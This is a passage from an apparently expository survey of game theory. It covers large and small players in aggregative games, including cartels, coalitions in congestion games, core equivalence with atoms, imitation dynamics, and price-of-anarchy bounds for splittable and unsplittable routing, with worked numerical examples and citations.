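The punishments also have to fall on the individuals who deviate. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that if the whole group suffers together, as in a price war, cooperation requires 1/(1 − δ) to be exponentially large in N. Some players may also not respond to incentives. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022), large populations cannot sustain voluntary contributions to a public good if some players never contribute, even when contributors can be rewarded individually.

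A cartel of maple syrup producers in Quebec meets the requirements for cooperation in a large group. It has more than 7000 members and accounts for over 90 per cent of Canadian production. It monitors each member's sales, and members who break the rules risk fines, the seizure of their syrup and eventually the loss of their farms. Most members are too small to affect the price noticeably, but a model in which they respond only to the price would wrongly predict that they compete.

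## What happens when a few large players face many small ones?

Many markets have a few large firms and thousands of small ones. Aumann suggested modelling them with a mixed population, in which some players have positive weight and the rest form a continuum. The aggregate then has two parts,

X = Σ w_i x_i + ∫ x_t dt,

where the sum covers the large players and the integral covers the small ones. In equilibrium, each large player meets the Nash condition, which counts the player's own effect on X, and almost every small player meets the Wardrop condition, which holds X fixed.

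Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, calls this a composite equilibrium and credits Harker with the first study of such games. At a composite equilibrium on parallel roads, independent drivers use only the roads with the shortest journey time, and each company uses only the roads where its marginal cost is lowest. If journey times are non-negative, strictly increasing, convex and continuously differentiable, there is exactly one composite equilibrium. The existence proof uses a standard theorem that a variational inequality has a solution when the feasible set is convex and compact and marginal costs are continuous.

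In *Existence and Optimality of Cournot-Nash Equilibria in a Bilateral Oligopoly with Atoms*, Busetto, Codognato and colleagues (2018) prove that an equilibrium also exists in a market where large and small traders exchange two goods, even if the large traders own all of one good.

### One large firm in the supply example

Suppose that one firm has weight 1/2 and a continuum of small firms has the other half. At price p, the small firms supply p per unit of weight and the large firm supplies 2p/3. Total supply is p/2 + p/3 = 5p/6, and since p = 90 − X, the price is 49.1 and X is 40.9. Per unit of weight, the large firm supplies 32.7 and earns 1071, while the small firms supply 49.1 and earn 1205.

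If every firm were small, the price would be 45 and each firm would earn 1012.5. If half of them let a single manager decide their output, the price rises to 49.1, and each member of this coalition gains about 59 while each outsider gains about 192. Outsiders gain more because everyone sells at the higher price, but only the members hold back output to maintain it. At that price, a member would earn 1205 if it supplied as much as an outsider does, but it supplies only 32.7 and earns 134 less.

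The outsiders' reaction also reduces the members' profit. If the outsiders had continued to supply 45, the large firm would have supplied 33.75 and earned 1139. But the higher price leads them to expand, which eliminates more than half of the large firm's gain. A large firm that could commit to its output before the others chose theirs would take this expansion into account, supplying 36 and earning 1080 at a price of 48.

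The gains depend on how much of the market the coalition controls:

| Weight of the coalition | Price | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.2 | 1013.3 | 1021.8 |
| 0.25 | 46.2 | 1022.5 | 1065.1 |
| 0.5 | 49.1 | 1071 | 1205 |
| 0.75 | 53.6 | 1173 | 1437 |
| 0.9 | 57.2 | 1268 | 1635 |

When the coalition's weight w is small, outsiders gain about 1012.5w² and members only about 1012.5w³, because the members' loss from producing less almost cancels their gain from the higher price.

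### Who would join?

A single small firm in the coalition cannot change the price by leaving, so it would earn the outsider's payoff if it left. Every member would therefore prefer to be outside, whatever the coalition's size. If members can leave one by one, the coalition dissolves, although they would all be better off if it survived.

Even fairly large groups gain by leaving. If firms with a fifth of the total weight leave the coalition of weight 1/2 and act independently, the price falls to 46.6, but they earn 1086 instead of 1071. Leaving makes them worse off only if nearly half of the members leave at once. A coalition like this therefore needs a merger or a binding contract to hold it together, and each firm would still prefer to stay out while the others sign.

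Merging can hurt firms that already have weight. If two of ten equal firms merge, their payoff per unit of weight falls from 1102 to 1098, while the other eight firms' payoff rises to 1120. The merged firm holds back more output than the two did separately, and the others expand in response.

Whether a group gains by forming a coalition depends on how everyone else is organised. Sultana and Kavitha (2024) model this in a congestion game. A group considering a new coalition has to predict how its opponents would regroup in response, and an arrangement is stable if no new coalition expects to do better.

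### Coalitions on the road

Wan studies drivers who all make the same trip and choose among parallel roads. Some drivers form coalitions, each with a coordinator who assigns its members to roads to minimise their total travel time. Wan proves that if the coalitions change the traffic at all, average travel time falls for every coalition and for the independent drivers. The independent drivers have the shortest travel time, and a smaller coalition never has a longer average travel time than a larger one.

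In one of Wan's examples, the first road takes 10 + X minutes and the second takes 1 + 10X minutes, where X is the load on the road and the total load is 1. Without coalitions, one-eleventh of the drivers take the first road and every journey lasts 10.09 minutes. If half of the drivers form a coalition, its members average 9.36 minutes and the independent drivers take 8.27. The independent drivers all use the second road, while the coalition sends over half of its members down the now slower first road to relieve the second.

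A coalition with a tenth of the traffic or less changes nothing here. When it moves members to the first road, independent drivers move the other way until both roads take the same time again. They can offset the coalition's move only while some of them still use the first road. In the supply example, even a small coalition raises the price slightly, because the outsiders' costs rise as they produce more, so they replace only part of the missing output.

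When there is only one coalition, its members' average cost falls as it grows, once it is large enough to have an effect. This is not guaranteed when there is another coalition. If half of the drivers in Wan's example have already formed a coalition, the other half take 8.27 minutes on average as independent drivers. Forming a second coalition raises their average to 8.45 and lowers the first coalition's from 9.36 to 8.45. In the supply example, by contrast, the second half of the market gains by merging, since its payoff rises from 1205 to 1296, which is what each of two equal firms earns.

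Wan also considers a population with a few fixed coalitions and many small ones. As the small coalitions shrink, the equilibrium converges to the composite equilibrium in which a continuum replaces them. One can therefore treat small haulage companies as independent drivers while modelling a large competitor as a player with weight.

On networks where drivers make different trips, a coalition can lengthen its own members' journeys. Suppose two groups of drivers, each of weight 1, share a road whose journey time in hours equals its load. The first group can also use a bypass that takes 7/8 + b/4 hours, where b is its load. The second group can instead use a separate road that always takes an hour. Without coalitions, half of each group uses the shared road and every journey takes an hour.

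If the first group forms a coalition, it moves another quarter of its traffic to the bypass to reduce congestion on the shared road. But drivers from the second group take the freed space, so the shared road still takes an hour while the bypass becomes slower. The coalition's average journey time rises by almost 5 per cent. According to *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games*, Catoni and Pallottino described a paradox of this kind, and several later papers studied it in more detail.

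### When large traders have no market power

In the early 1970s, economists studied large and small traders with a different concept, the core. An allocation of goods is in the core if no group of traders could make all its members better off by trading only among themselves. Aumann proved in 1964 that in a continuum of traders, the core consists exactly of the competitive allocations, those that can result when everyone takes market prices as given. One might expect large traders to do better than they would under a competitive allocation.

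Large traders often cannot gain an advantage from their size. Gabszewicz and Mertens (1971), in *An Equivalence Theorem for the Core of an Economy*, found a condition on the size of the atoms (the large traders) under which the core remains competitive. The HET Website explains that even a single large trader may have no advantage if there are small traders of the same type, with the same preferences and the same goods in proportion to their size, because others can trade with them instead.

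Shitovitz (1973), in *Oligopoly in Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, showed that the core is also competitive if there are two large traders of the same type, even if one is larger than the other. Shitovitz's example is a town with one hotel of a hundred rooms and another of three. Suppose the large hotel charges $100 and the small one $50 for rooms of the same quality. The small hotel could drop its three guests and offer their rooms to three of the large hotel's guests for $70. The small hotel and its new guests would all be better off, so the original allocation is not in the core.

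The large hotel could take in the three guests who lost their rooms with almost no effect on its business. The core doesn't account for this, because it depends only on whether some group can do better, not on what happens to everyone else afterwards. The HET Website calls this aspect of the theory "rather ridiculous", and it is a good reason not to read the theorem as a prediction about hotel prices.

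The HET Website also presents a proof by Greenberg and Shitovitz, which replaces the large traders with a continuum of small copies. Aumann's theorem implies that some group in this new market can do better on its own if an allocation is not competitive. Vind proved that such a group can have any size short of the whole market. With two or more large traders, the group can therefore be big enough to include copies that add up to at least one large trader, and the proof then trims the group so that they add up to exactly one. If preferences are convex, the original large trader would accept the average of what these copies get, so the same improvement is possible in the original market. The argument fails with only one large trader, because the group might have to be the whole market.

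The theorem does not carry over to games in which large traders choose quantities. Codognato and Gabszewicz give an example in which the large traders are atoms of the same type, but the outcome is not competitive when they act strategically and the small traders take prices as given. The two firms in the supply example are also of the same type, yet they keep the price at 54, above the competitive 45. Neither firm can offer a private deal to the other's customers.

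Shitovitz also proved that at any core allocation, a small trader's final goods are worth no more than the goods the trader started with. This is consistent with the supply example, where small firms benefit from having a large one in the market, because Shitovitz values both sets of goods at the same prices, while the gain from 1012.5 to 1205 comes from a change in the price.

### Large players who act as if they were small

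An aggregate-taker is a player with weight who nevertheless treats the aggregate as fixed, by mistake or out of habit.

Suppose the supply example has two firms of weight 1/2, one an aggregate-taker and the other strategic. The aggregate-taker supplies p and its rival supplies 2p/3, as the small firms and the large firm did before. The price is again 49.1, the aggregate-taker earns 1205 and the strategic firm earns 1071. The equations are the same because they depend only on how the players behave, and small firms that make up half the market behave just like one large firm that ignores its own influence.

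The aggregate-taker earns more than its rival, but less than it would by acting strategically. Its payoff is 1205, whereas two strategic firms would earn 1296 each. Even if the rival's output stayed at 32.7, the aggregate-taker could raise its payoff to 1356 by cutting its supply to 36.8. Compared with that supply, its higher output lowers its own payoff by 151 and the rival's by about 201.

### Why imitation favours aggregate-taking

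If firms copy whichever competitor earns the most, being ahead of one's rivals matters more than earning a high profit. Take two firms that can each supply either 36, the Nash output, or 45, the output at which an aggregate-taker would be content if everyone chose it:

| Outputs | First firm's payoff | Second firm's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both supply 36 | 1296 | 1296 |
| First supplies 45, second supplies 36 | 1215 | 1134 |
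| Both supply 45 | 1012.5 | 1012.5 |

A firm that switches from supplying 36 to 45 always lowers its own payoff. But when one firm supplies 36 and the other 45, the one supplying 45 earns more, so its rival copies it and both end up with a payoff of 1012.5.

The economist Mark Schaffer observed this effect in a market with two firms and called it spiteful, since a firm can get ahead by harming its competitor more than itself. Schaffer also defined an evolutionarily stable strategy for a finite population. When everyone uses such a strategy, a player who switches to a different one earns no more than the others. The usual definition assumes an infinite population, where one player's switch does not affect the others' payoffs, so a player can get ahead only by earning more.

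Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended Schaffer's result to any number of identical firms. The supply example shows why it holds. At a price of p, a firm that supplies 45 earns

(45 − q)(p − (45 + q)/2)

more than a firm that supplies q. If some firms supply 45 and the others supply a smaller amount q, total supply is below 45 and the price is above 45, so both factors are positive. If q is larger than 45, both factors are negative. Either way, the firms that supply 45 earn more, however many of them there are.

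Vega-Redondo then let firms choose repeatedly from a finite list of outputs. In each period, firms copy an output that earned the highest profit in the previous period, but occasionally a firm experiments with a random output. When experiments are very rare, the firms spend almost all their time at the competitive output. If all firms produce the same amount and it isn't the competitive output, one firm's experiment with the competitive output is enough to lead the others to it, while a single experiment can never lead them away from it.

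The result holds for any symmetric aggregative game in which a player's incentive to do more weakens as the aggregate rises, provided that the aggregate-taking action is the only best choice at the aggregate it produces. Alós-Ferrer and Ania showed this in *The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small* (2002), a working paper published in revised form as *The evolutionary stability of perfectly competitive behavior* (2005). Schipper proved a similar generalisation in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2001).

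In a contest for a prize, imitation can lead players to spend more than in a Nash equilibrium. If each player's chance of winning is proportional to their spending raised to a power below one, two aggregate-takers spend twice as much as two strategic players. Aggregate-takers who share a fishing ground or a pasture also overuse it even more than strategic players would.

Alós-Ferrer and Ania show that when a higher aggregate strengthens the incentive to do more, every evolutionarily stable strategy is aggregate-taking, but an aggregate-taking strategy may not be evolutionarily stable. Diamond's search game is of this type. In their version of it, an aggregate-taking strategy is sure to be stable only if the marginal cost of effort rises steeply enough.

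### Does imitation really lead there?

The imitation rule is naive because it compares only current payoffs. When a firm switches from 36 to 45, its own payoff drops from 1296 to 1215, yet its rival copies the switch. In *Robustness of perfectly competitive equilibria to memory in imitative learning* (2009), Alós-Ferrer and Ania let players remember at least one earlier period and copy the action with the highest payoff in memory, so both firms would return to 36.

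With memory, a single experiment can no longer move the firms away from any common output between 36 and 45, but two simultaneous experiments can. Suppose that both firms supply 40 and earn 1200. If one tries 39 while the other tries 41, the price stays at 50 and the firm supplying 41 earns 1209.5. This is more than either earned before, so both adopt 41. Repeated steps of this kind raise the common output to 45.

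The firms can also return to lower output. If both supply 45 and one tries 20 while the other tries 60, the firm supplying 60 earns 1200 and the other copies it, after which both earn nothing. Once they have forgotten the earlier profits, a single experiment with 36 earns more than they do at 60, and they adopt it. Alós-Ferrer and Ania prove that, under some further conditions on payoffs, every common action from the Nash to the aggregate-taking one continues to appear in the long run, so imitation with memory no longer leads only to the competitive outcome.

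Vega-Redondo's result also requires the firms to be identical. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010), in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior*, show that with even the slightest difference in costs, every outcome in which all firms choose the same output occurs some of the time in the long run. For example, a firm with slightly lower fixed costs can change its output by a small enough amount in either direction and still have the highest profit, so the others copy it. A series of such steps can take them to any output.

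Apesteguia and colleagues then ran laboratory experiments to test whether this fragility matters in practice. The competitive outcome still predicted the participants' behavior well, contrary to the researchers' theory.

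## Does player weight make the total outcome better or worse?

Large players reduce total delay in the simplest road networks but increase it in others. A player who controls more of the traffic on a congested road bears more of the delay that this traffic causes, and so has more reason to limit it.

### Pigou's two roads

In the standard example, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, traffic of total weight 1 can take either of two roads. A journey takes X hours on the variable road, where X is the road's load, and always one hour on the fixed road. Independent drivers all take the variable road because it is never slower, so every journey takes an hour. If half the drivers took the fixed road, their journeys would still take an hour, but the other half's would take 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, the lowest possible.

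Now suppose that n equal companies share the traffic and can split their fleets. Each has a load of X/n on the variable road, so its marginal cost there is X + X/n. On the fixed road it is 1. The two are equal when X = n/(n + 1), and the total cost is then

X² + (1 − X) = 1 − n/(n + 1)².

| Players | Load on the variable road | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Two equal | 0.667 | 0.778 |
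| Ten equal | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| Continuum | 1 | 1 |

A single company reaches the optimum because all the delay it causes falls on its own lorries. When there are ten companies, each counts only a tenth of the delay it causes, so it keeps most of its fleet on the variable road.

Mergers also reduce the total cost here. A company's best load on the variable road is 1 − X whatever its size, as long as it has that much traffic, so a larger company sends its extra lorries down the fixed road. If two of the ten companies merge, the total cost falls from 0.917 to 0.91. With two companies, a 60/40 split of the traffic gives the same total cost as an equal split. With a 90/10 split, the small company sends all its lorries down the variable road, and the total cost falls to 0.7525.

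In *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*, Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses prove that the pattern in the table holds on any network if the companies are equal and all make the same trip. Total travel time never falls as the number of companies, n, rises, and it never exceeds the total with independent drivers. The proof uses the fact that the equilibrium minimises a weighted average of total travel time and the Beckmann potential. As n grows, the weight on total travel time shrinks, so the equilibrium cannot move to a profile with a lower total travel time.

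### How large players can raise total cost

In *Traffic Equilibrium Paradoxes* (1991), Catoni and Pallottino gave numerical examples in which total cost does not fall when fewer, larger players replace many independent ones. They were interested in route guidance systems, which reroute vehicles to reduce congestion. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses based the following example on Catoni and Pallottino's work.

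Two groups of drivers make different trips, and each can use its own road or a shared road. The first group has a weight of 2 and the second has a weight of 3. The journey time equals the load on the shared road and on the first group's own road, and is twice the load on the second group's own road.

| | Independent drivers | Two companies |
|---|---|---|
| Load on the first group's road | 2 | 1.48 |
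| Load on the shared road | 2 | 2.43 |
| Load on the second group's road | 1 | 1.09 |
| Cost to the first group | 4 | 3.46 |
| Cost to the second group | 6 | 7.02 |
| Total cost | 10 | 10.48 |

The independent drivers reach the optimum, although they ignore the delay they cause. When journey times are proportional to load, one more unit of traffic on a road adds twice that road's journey time to the total cost, so drivers who compare journey times also rank the roads by their effect on total cost.

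The share of this delay that a company ignores can differ between roads. When the roads carry the loads that independent drivers would produce, an extra unit of traffic on either of the first group's roads adds 4 to the total cost. The first company counts all 4 on its own road, because every lorry there belongs to it. On the shared road, where it has no lorries yet, it counts only the extra unit's own journey time, which is 2. It therefore moves traffic to the shared road, and most of the resulting delay falls on the second company.

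If the two companies merged, the new company would take every delay into account and the total cost would return to 10. So concentration first raises the total cost and then lowers it.

In this example the first company gains at the second's expense. The coalition in the previous section that lengthened its own members' journeys also raised the total cost. Companies that control much of a city's traffic may become more common. *Complexity and Parametric Computation of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* gives navigation services and ride-sharing platforms as examples. A service that minimises its customers' total travel time could leave them worse off than if each had taken the quickest route. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses expect this to be very rare in practice, because they constructed their examples to produce it.

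### Networks where weight does no harm

The paradox needs players with different trips, or at least a more complicated network than Pigou's. *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks* (Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang, 2010) studies the "price of collusion", which is the total cost at the worst Nash equilibrium of splittable players divided by the total cost with independent drivers. The paper proves that this ratio is at most 1 if all players share an origin and a destination, the network is series-parallel, and delays are convex and do not fall with load. Earlier work had established this for parallel roads. The bound also holds for players with the same trip if they are of equal size, or if every delay is a multiple of the same power of the load. In the last case, both independent drivers and companies are already at the optimum.

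For affine delays, the proof begins with companies of equal size, whose total cost is no higher than that of independent drivers. It then reduces the companies to their actual sizes one at a time, starting with the smallest, and divides the traffic they give up equally among the larger ones. On a series-parallel network, a larger company has more load than a smaller one on every road that either of them uses. Bhaskar and colleagues use this to show that total cost never rises during these reductions. They also show that no convex delays give a higher price of collusion than affine ones.

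A toll can make up for the delay that a company ignores. If company i has a load of x_i on a road with total load X, the toll is (X − x_i)c'(X), evaluated at the optimal loads. With two equal companies in Pigou's example, this is a quarter of an hour on the variable road. Each company's marginal cost there becomes 3X/2 + 1/4, which equals 1 at the optimal load of one half. If the companies differ in size, the larger one pays a lower toll per lorry. According to Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, later work proved that tolls leading to the optimum always exist.

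### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy of a game is the total cost at its worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed this measure in 1999. For a class of games, such as those with affine costs, it is the highest ratio of any game in the class. Pigou's example with independent drivers has a ratio of 1/0.75 = 4/3.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2002 that no nonatomic game with affine costs has a higher ratio. A short proof starts from the variational inequality. Let X be the equilibrium load on a road and Y the optimal load. At a Wardrop equilibrium,

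Σ c(X)X ≤ Σ c(X)Y.

If c(X) = aX + b, each term on the right equals c(Y)Y + a(X − Y)Y. Since (X − Y)Y is at most X²/4, the a(X − Y)Y parts sum to at most a quarter of the equilibrium cost. Three-quarters of the equilibrium cost is therefore at most the optimal cost, so the equilibrium cost is at most 4/3 of the optimal cost.

For splittable players with weight, the own-effect term adds a·x_i(y_i − x_i) to the right-hand side for each player and road, where x_i and y_i are the player's equilibrium and optimal loads. This is at most a·y_i²/4, so the sum over all players on a road is at most aY²/4. The quarter in the proof then becomes a third, because (X − Y)Y + Y²/4 is at most X²/3, and the bound rises to 3/2. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses also give a bound for n players, (3n + 1)/(2n + 2), which exceeds 4/3 only when n is greater than five.

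Two earlier papers had claimed that 4/3 was still the limit for splittable players, and *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, 2005) repeated the claim. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses disproved it with an example in which a company of weight 1 and a group of independent drivers with total weight 1 share a road whose journey time equals its load. The drivers also have a road of their own that always takes 1.9, and the company has one that always takes 2.8. At equilibrium, all the drivers and nine-tenths of the company's lorries use the shared road, and the total cost is 3.89. At the optimum, only the company uses the shared road and the total cost is 2.9, so the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is 1.341, which is above 4/3. If independent drivers replaced the company, the total cost at equilibrium would be 3.80.

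The ratio can come closer to 3/2. Suppose each of very many companies has one unit of work, made up of small jobs. A job can go through its company's own two machines or through three machines owned by other companies. Each machine causes a delay equal to its load. If every job uses its own company's machines, all loads are 1 and each job takes 2, which is the optimum. Independent owners of the jobs would choose this, since sending a job elsewhere takes 3.

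A company, however, sends 40 per cent of its jobs away, because it spreads them so thinly that they hardly delay one another and it ignores the delay they cause to other companies' jobs. Every machine then has a load of 1.2. The marginal cost is 2 × (1.2 + 0.6) = 3.6 at home and 3 × 1.2 = 3.6 elsewhere, so this is an equilibrium. The average job takes 2.88, or 1.44 times the optimum. With five machines at home and seven elsewhere, the ratio is just over 1.456.

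Pigou's example is the worst case for independent drivers when cost functions are affine, and weight reduces total travel time in it. The bound for companies can still be higher than 4/3, because it has to cover every game with affine cost functions, including those in which weight itself causes the inefficiency. Roughgarden and Schoppmann (2015), in *Local smoothness and the price of anarchy in splittable congestion games*, characterised the worst case for splittable players in terms of the cost functions allowed.

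### Players who cannot split their load

The ratio can be much higher when each player must choose a single route. In an example from Awerbuch and colleagues, one-way roads connect three towns, U, V and W. The roads to U have no delay. The roads from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V each have a delay equal to their load, and one player of weight 1 needs to make each of these four trips. If they all travel directly, each has a delay of 1 and the total cost is 4.

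In another equilibrium, everyone goes through the third town. The two roads from U then have a load of 2, and the roads between V and W have a load of 1. The players who start at U have a delay of 3 and the others a delay of 2, so the total cost is 10. If the player going from U to V switched to the direct road, its load would rise from 2 to 3. If the player going from V to W did the same, the load on that direct road would rise from 1 to 2. Neither gains by switching, and the same is true of the other two players. A player of weight zero would switch, because joining the direct road would not raise its load.

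The ratio in this example is 2.5. It rises to about 2.618 if the two players who start at U instead each have a weight of (1 + √5)/2, the golden ratio. Awerbuch and colleagues prove that these are the highest possible ratios for equal and unequal weights, respectively.

To see where 2.618 comes from, suppose that the delay on every road equals its load. A player of weight w who switched to its optimal route would have a delay of at most X + w on each road of that route. No player gains by switching, so multiplying by the weights and adding up gives

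ΣX² ≤ ΣXY + ΣY².

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that ΣXY is at most the square root of ΣX² times ΣY². Applying it to ΣX² ≤ ΣXY + ΣY² gives r² ≤ r + 1, where r is the square root of the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost. The largest r that satisfies this is the golden ratio, so the equilibrium cost is at most about 2.618 times the optimal cost. When all players have weight 1, loads are whole numbers and ΣY can replace ΣY² as the last sum in the original inequality. Since XY + Y is at most X²/3 + 5Y²/3 for whole numbers, the bound is then 5/2.

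| Players | Price of anarchy with affine costs |
|---|---|
| Nonatomic | 4/3 |
| Atomic, splittable | At least 1.456 and at most 1.5 |
| Atomic, unsplittable, equal weights | 2.5 |
| Atomic, unsplittable, unequal weights | About 2.618 |

The models differ more when costs are steeper. For quadratic costs, the price of anarchy is 1.626 for nonatomic players (independent drivers), while the bound of Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses for splittable players (companies) is about 2.56. Whatever the cost functions, the total cost of independent drivers is never higher than the optimal cost with twice as much traffic. Companies can exceed that limit when costs are very steep, but for affine costs their total cost is at most the optimal cost with a third more traffic.

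The price of anarchy describes only the worst equilibrium. The best equilibrium in the three-town example is optimal, and a planner who could suggest routes might lead the players to it. *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (Christodoulou, Gairing and colleagues, 2018) studies the same ratio for the best equilibrium. With affine costs and equal weights, this ratio is at most about 1.577. For polynomial costs of degree d, it is at most d + 1 when weights are equal, but can grow exponentially with d when they are unequal. Even a well-informed planner can therefore lack a good equilibrium to suggest when weights are unequal. The price of anarchy, by contrast, grows with d at about the same rate in both cases.

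### What happens as the weights vanish

The bad equilibrium in the three-town example disappears if two players of weight 1/2 replace each original player. A player on the detour from U to V would still have a delay of 3, but could now reduce it to 2.5 by switching to the direct road. The only pure equilibrium left is the optimal one.

*The Price of Anarchy in Large Games* (2015) shows that, for unsplittable players with affine costs, the bound on the price of anarchy falls to the nonatomic 4/3 as the number of players n grows, provided that the optimal total cost grows at least in proportion to n. If the cost functions also have bounded slopes, the excess over 4/3 shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The proof uses the same inequality as the nonatomic bound, because a small player adds little to the load on a road it joins.

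This limits the ratio but does not determine it for a particular network. Cominetti and colleagues also prove that the price of anarchy converges to that of the limiting nonatomic game. The ratio for the best equilibrium converges too. In the three-town network, for example, both ratios tend to 1.

The players must become small relative to the roads they use, though. A thousand separate copies of the three-town network have 4000 players, each with 0.025 per cent of the traffic, but the price of anarchy is still 2.5.

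Inefficiency can also disappear as traffic grows. In *A convergence analysis of the price of anarchy in atomic congestion games*, Wu, Möhring and colleagues (2021) study unsplittable players on a fixed network as the total demand T increases. If all cost functions are polynomials of the same degree and the largest player has demand d, the price of anarchy for pure equilibria exceeds 1 by at most terms of order 1/T and √(d/T). In heavy traffic, the highest power of the load dominates every cost function, and independent drivers are at the optimum when all costs are multiples of the same power.

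On the earlier roads with travel times X_A and X_B + 1/2, independent drivers' total travel time is 4.3 per cent above the optimum when the total load is 1, but only 0.06 per cent above it when the load is 10. For the gap to vanish as the load grows, the largest player's share of demand must also tend to zero. If the four players in the three-town example all grow in proportion to T, the ratio remains 2.5.

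Actual traffic seems far from the worst case. Wu and colleagues describe a study of students' journeys in Singapore that found their route choices were close to optimal.

### Whose payoffs count?

In a congestion game, everyone delayed by extra traffic is a player, so total cost includes all the harm. In a market, extra output lowers the price, which hurts the sellers but helps the buyers by the same amount on every unit they would have bought anyway. The buyers are not players in the supply example, and a large seller who holds back output ignores their loss.

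Their gain can be measured by what they would have been willing to pay beyond the price, which comes to X²/2.

| Firms | Sellers' total payoff | Buyers' gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1350 | 450 | 1800 |
| Two equal | 1296 | 648 | 1944 |
| Ten equal | 1102 | 918 | 2020 |
| Continuum | 1012.5 | 1012.5 | 2025 |

Sellers' combined profit is highest with a single firm. A continuum of firms is best for buyers, and it also gives the highest sum of sellers' profits and buyers' gains, because firms of weight zero produce every unit that is worth more to a buyer than it costs to make.

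Whether a merger improves the total outcome therefore depends on whose payoffs are counted. When two of the ten firms merge, the sellers' total payoff rises by about 13, while the buyers lose about 16. *Cournot Competition Networked Markets* also separates firms' profits from consumers' gains, and examines how mergers and entry into new markets affect each when firms can sell in several markets.
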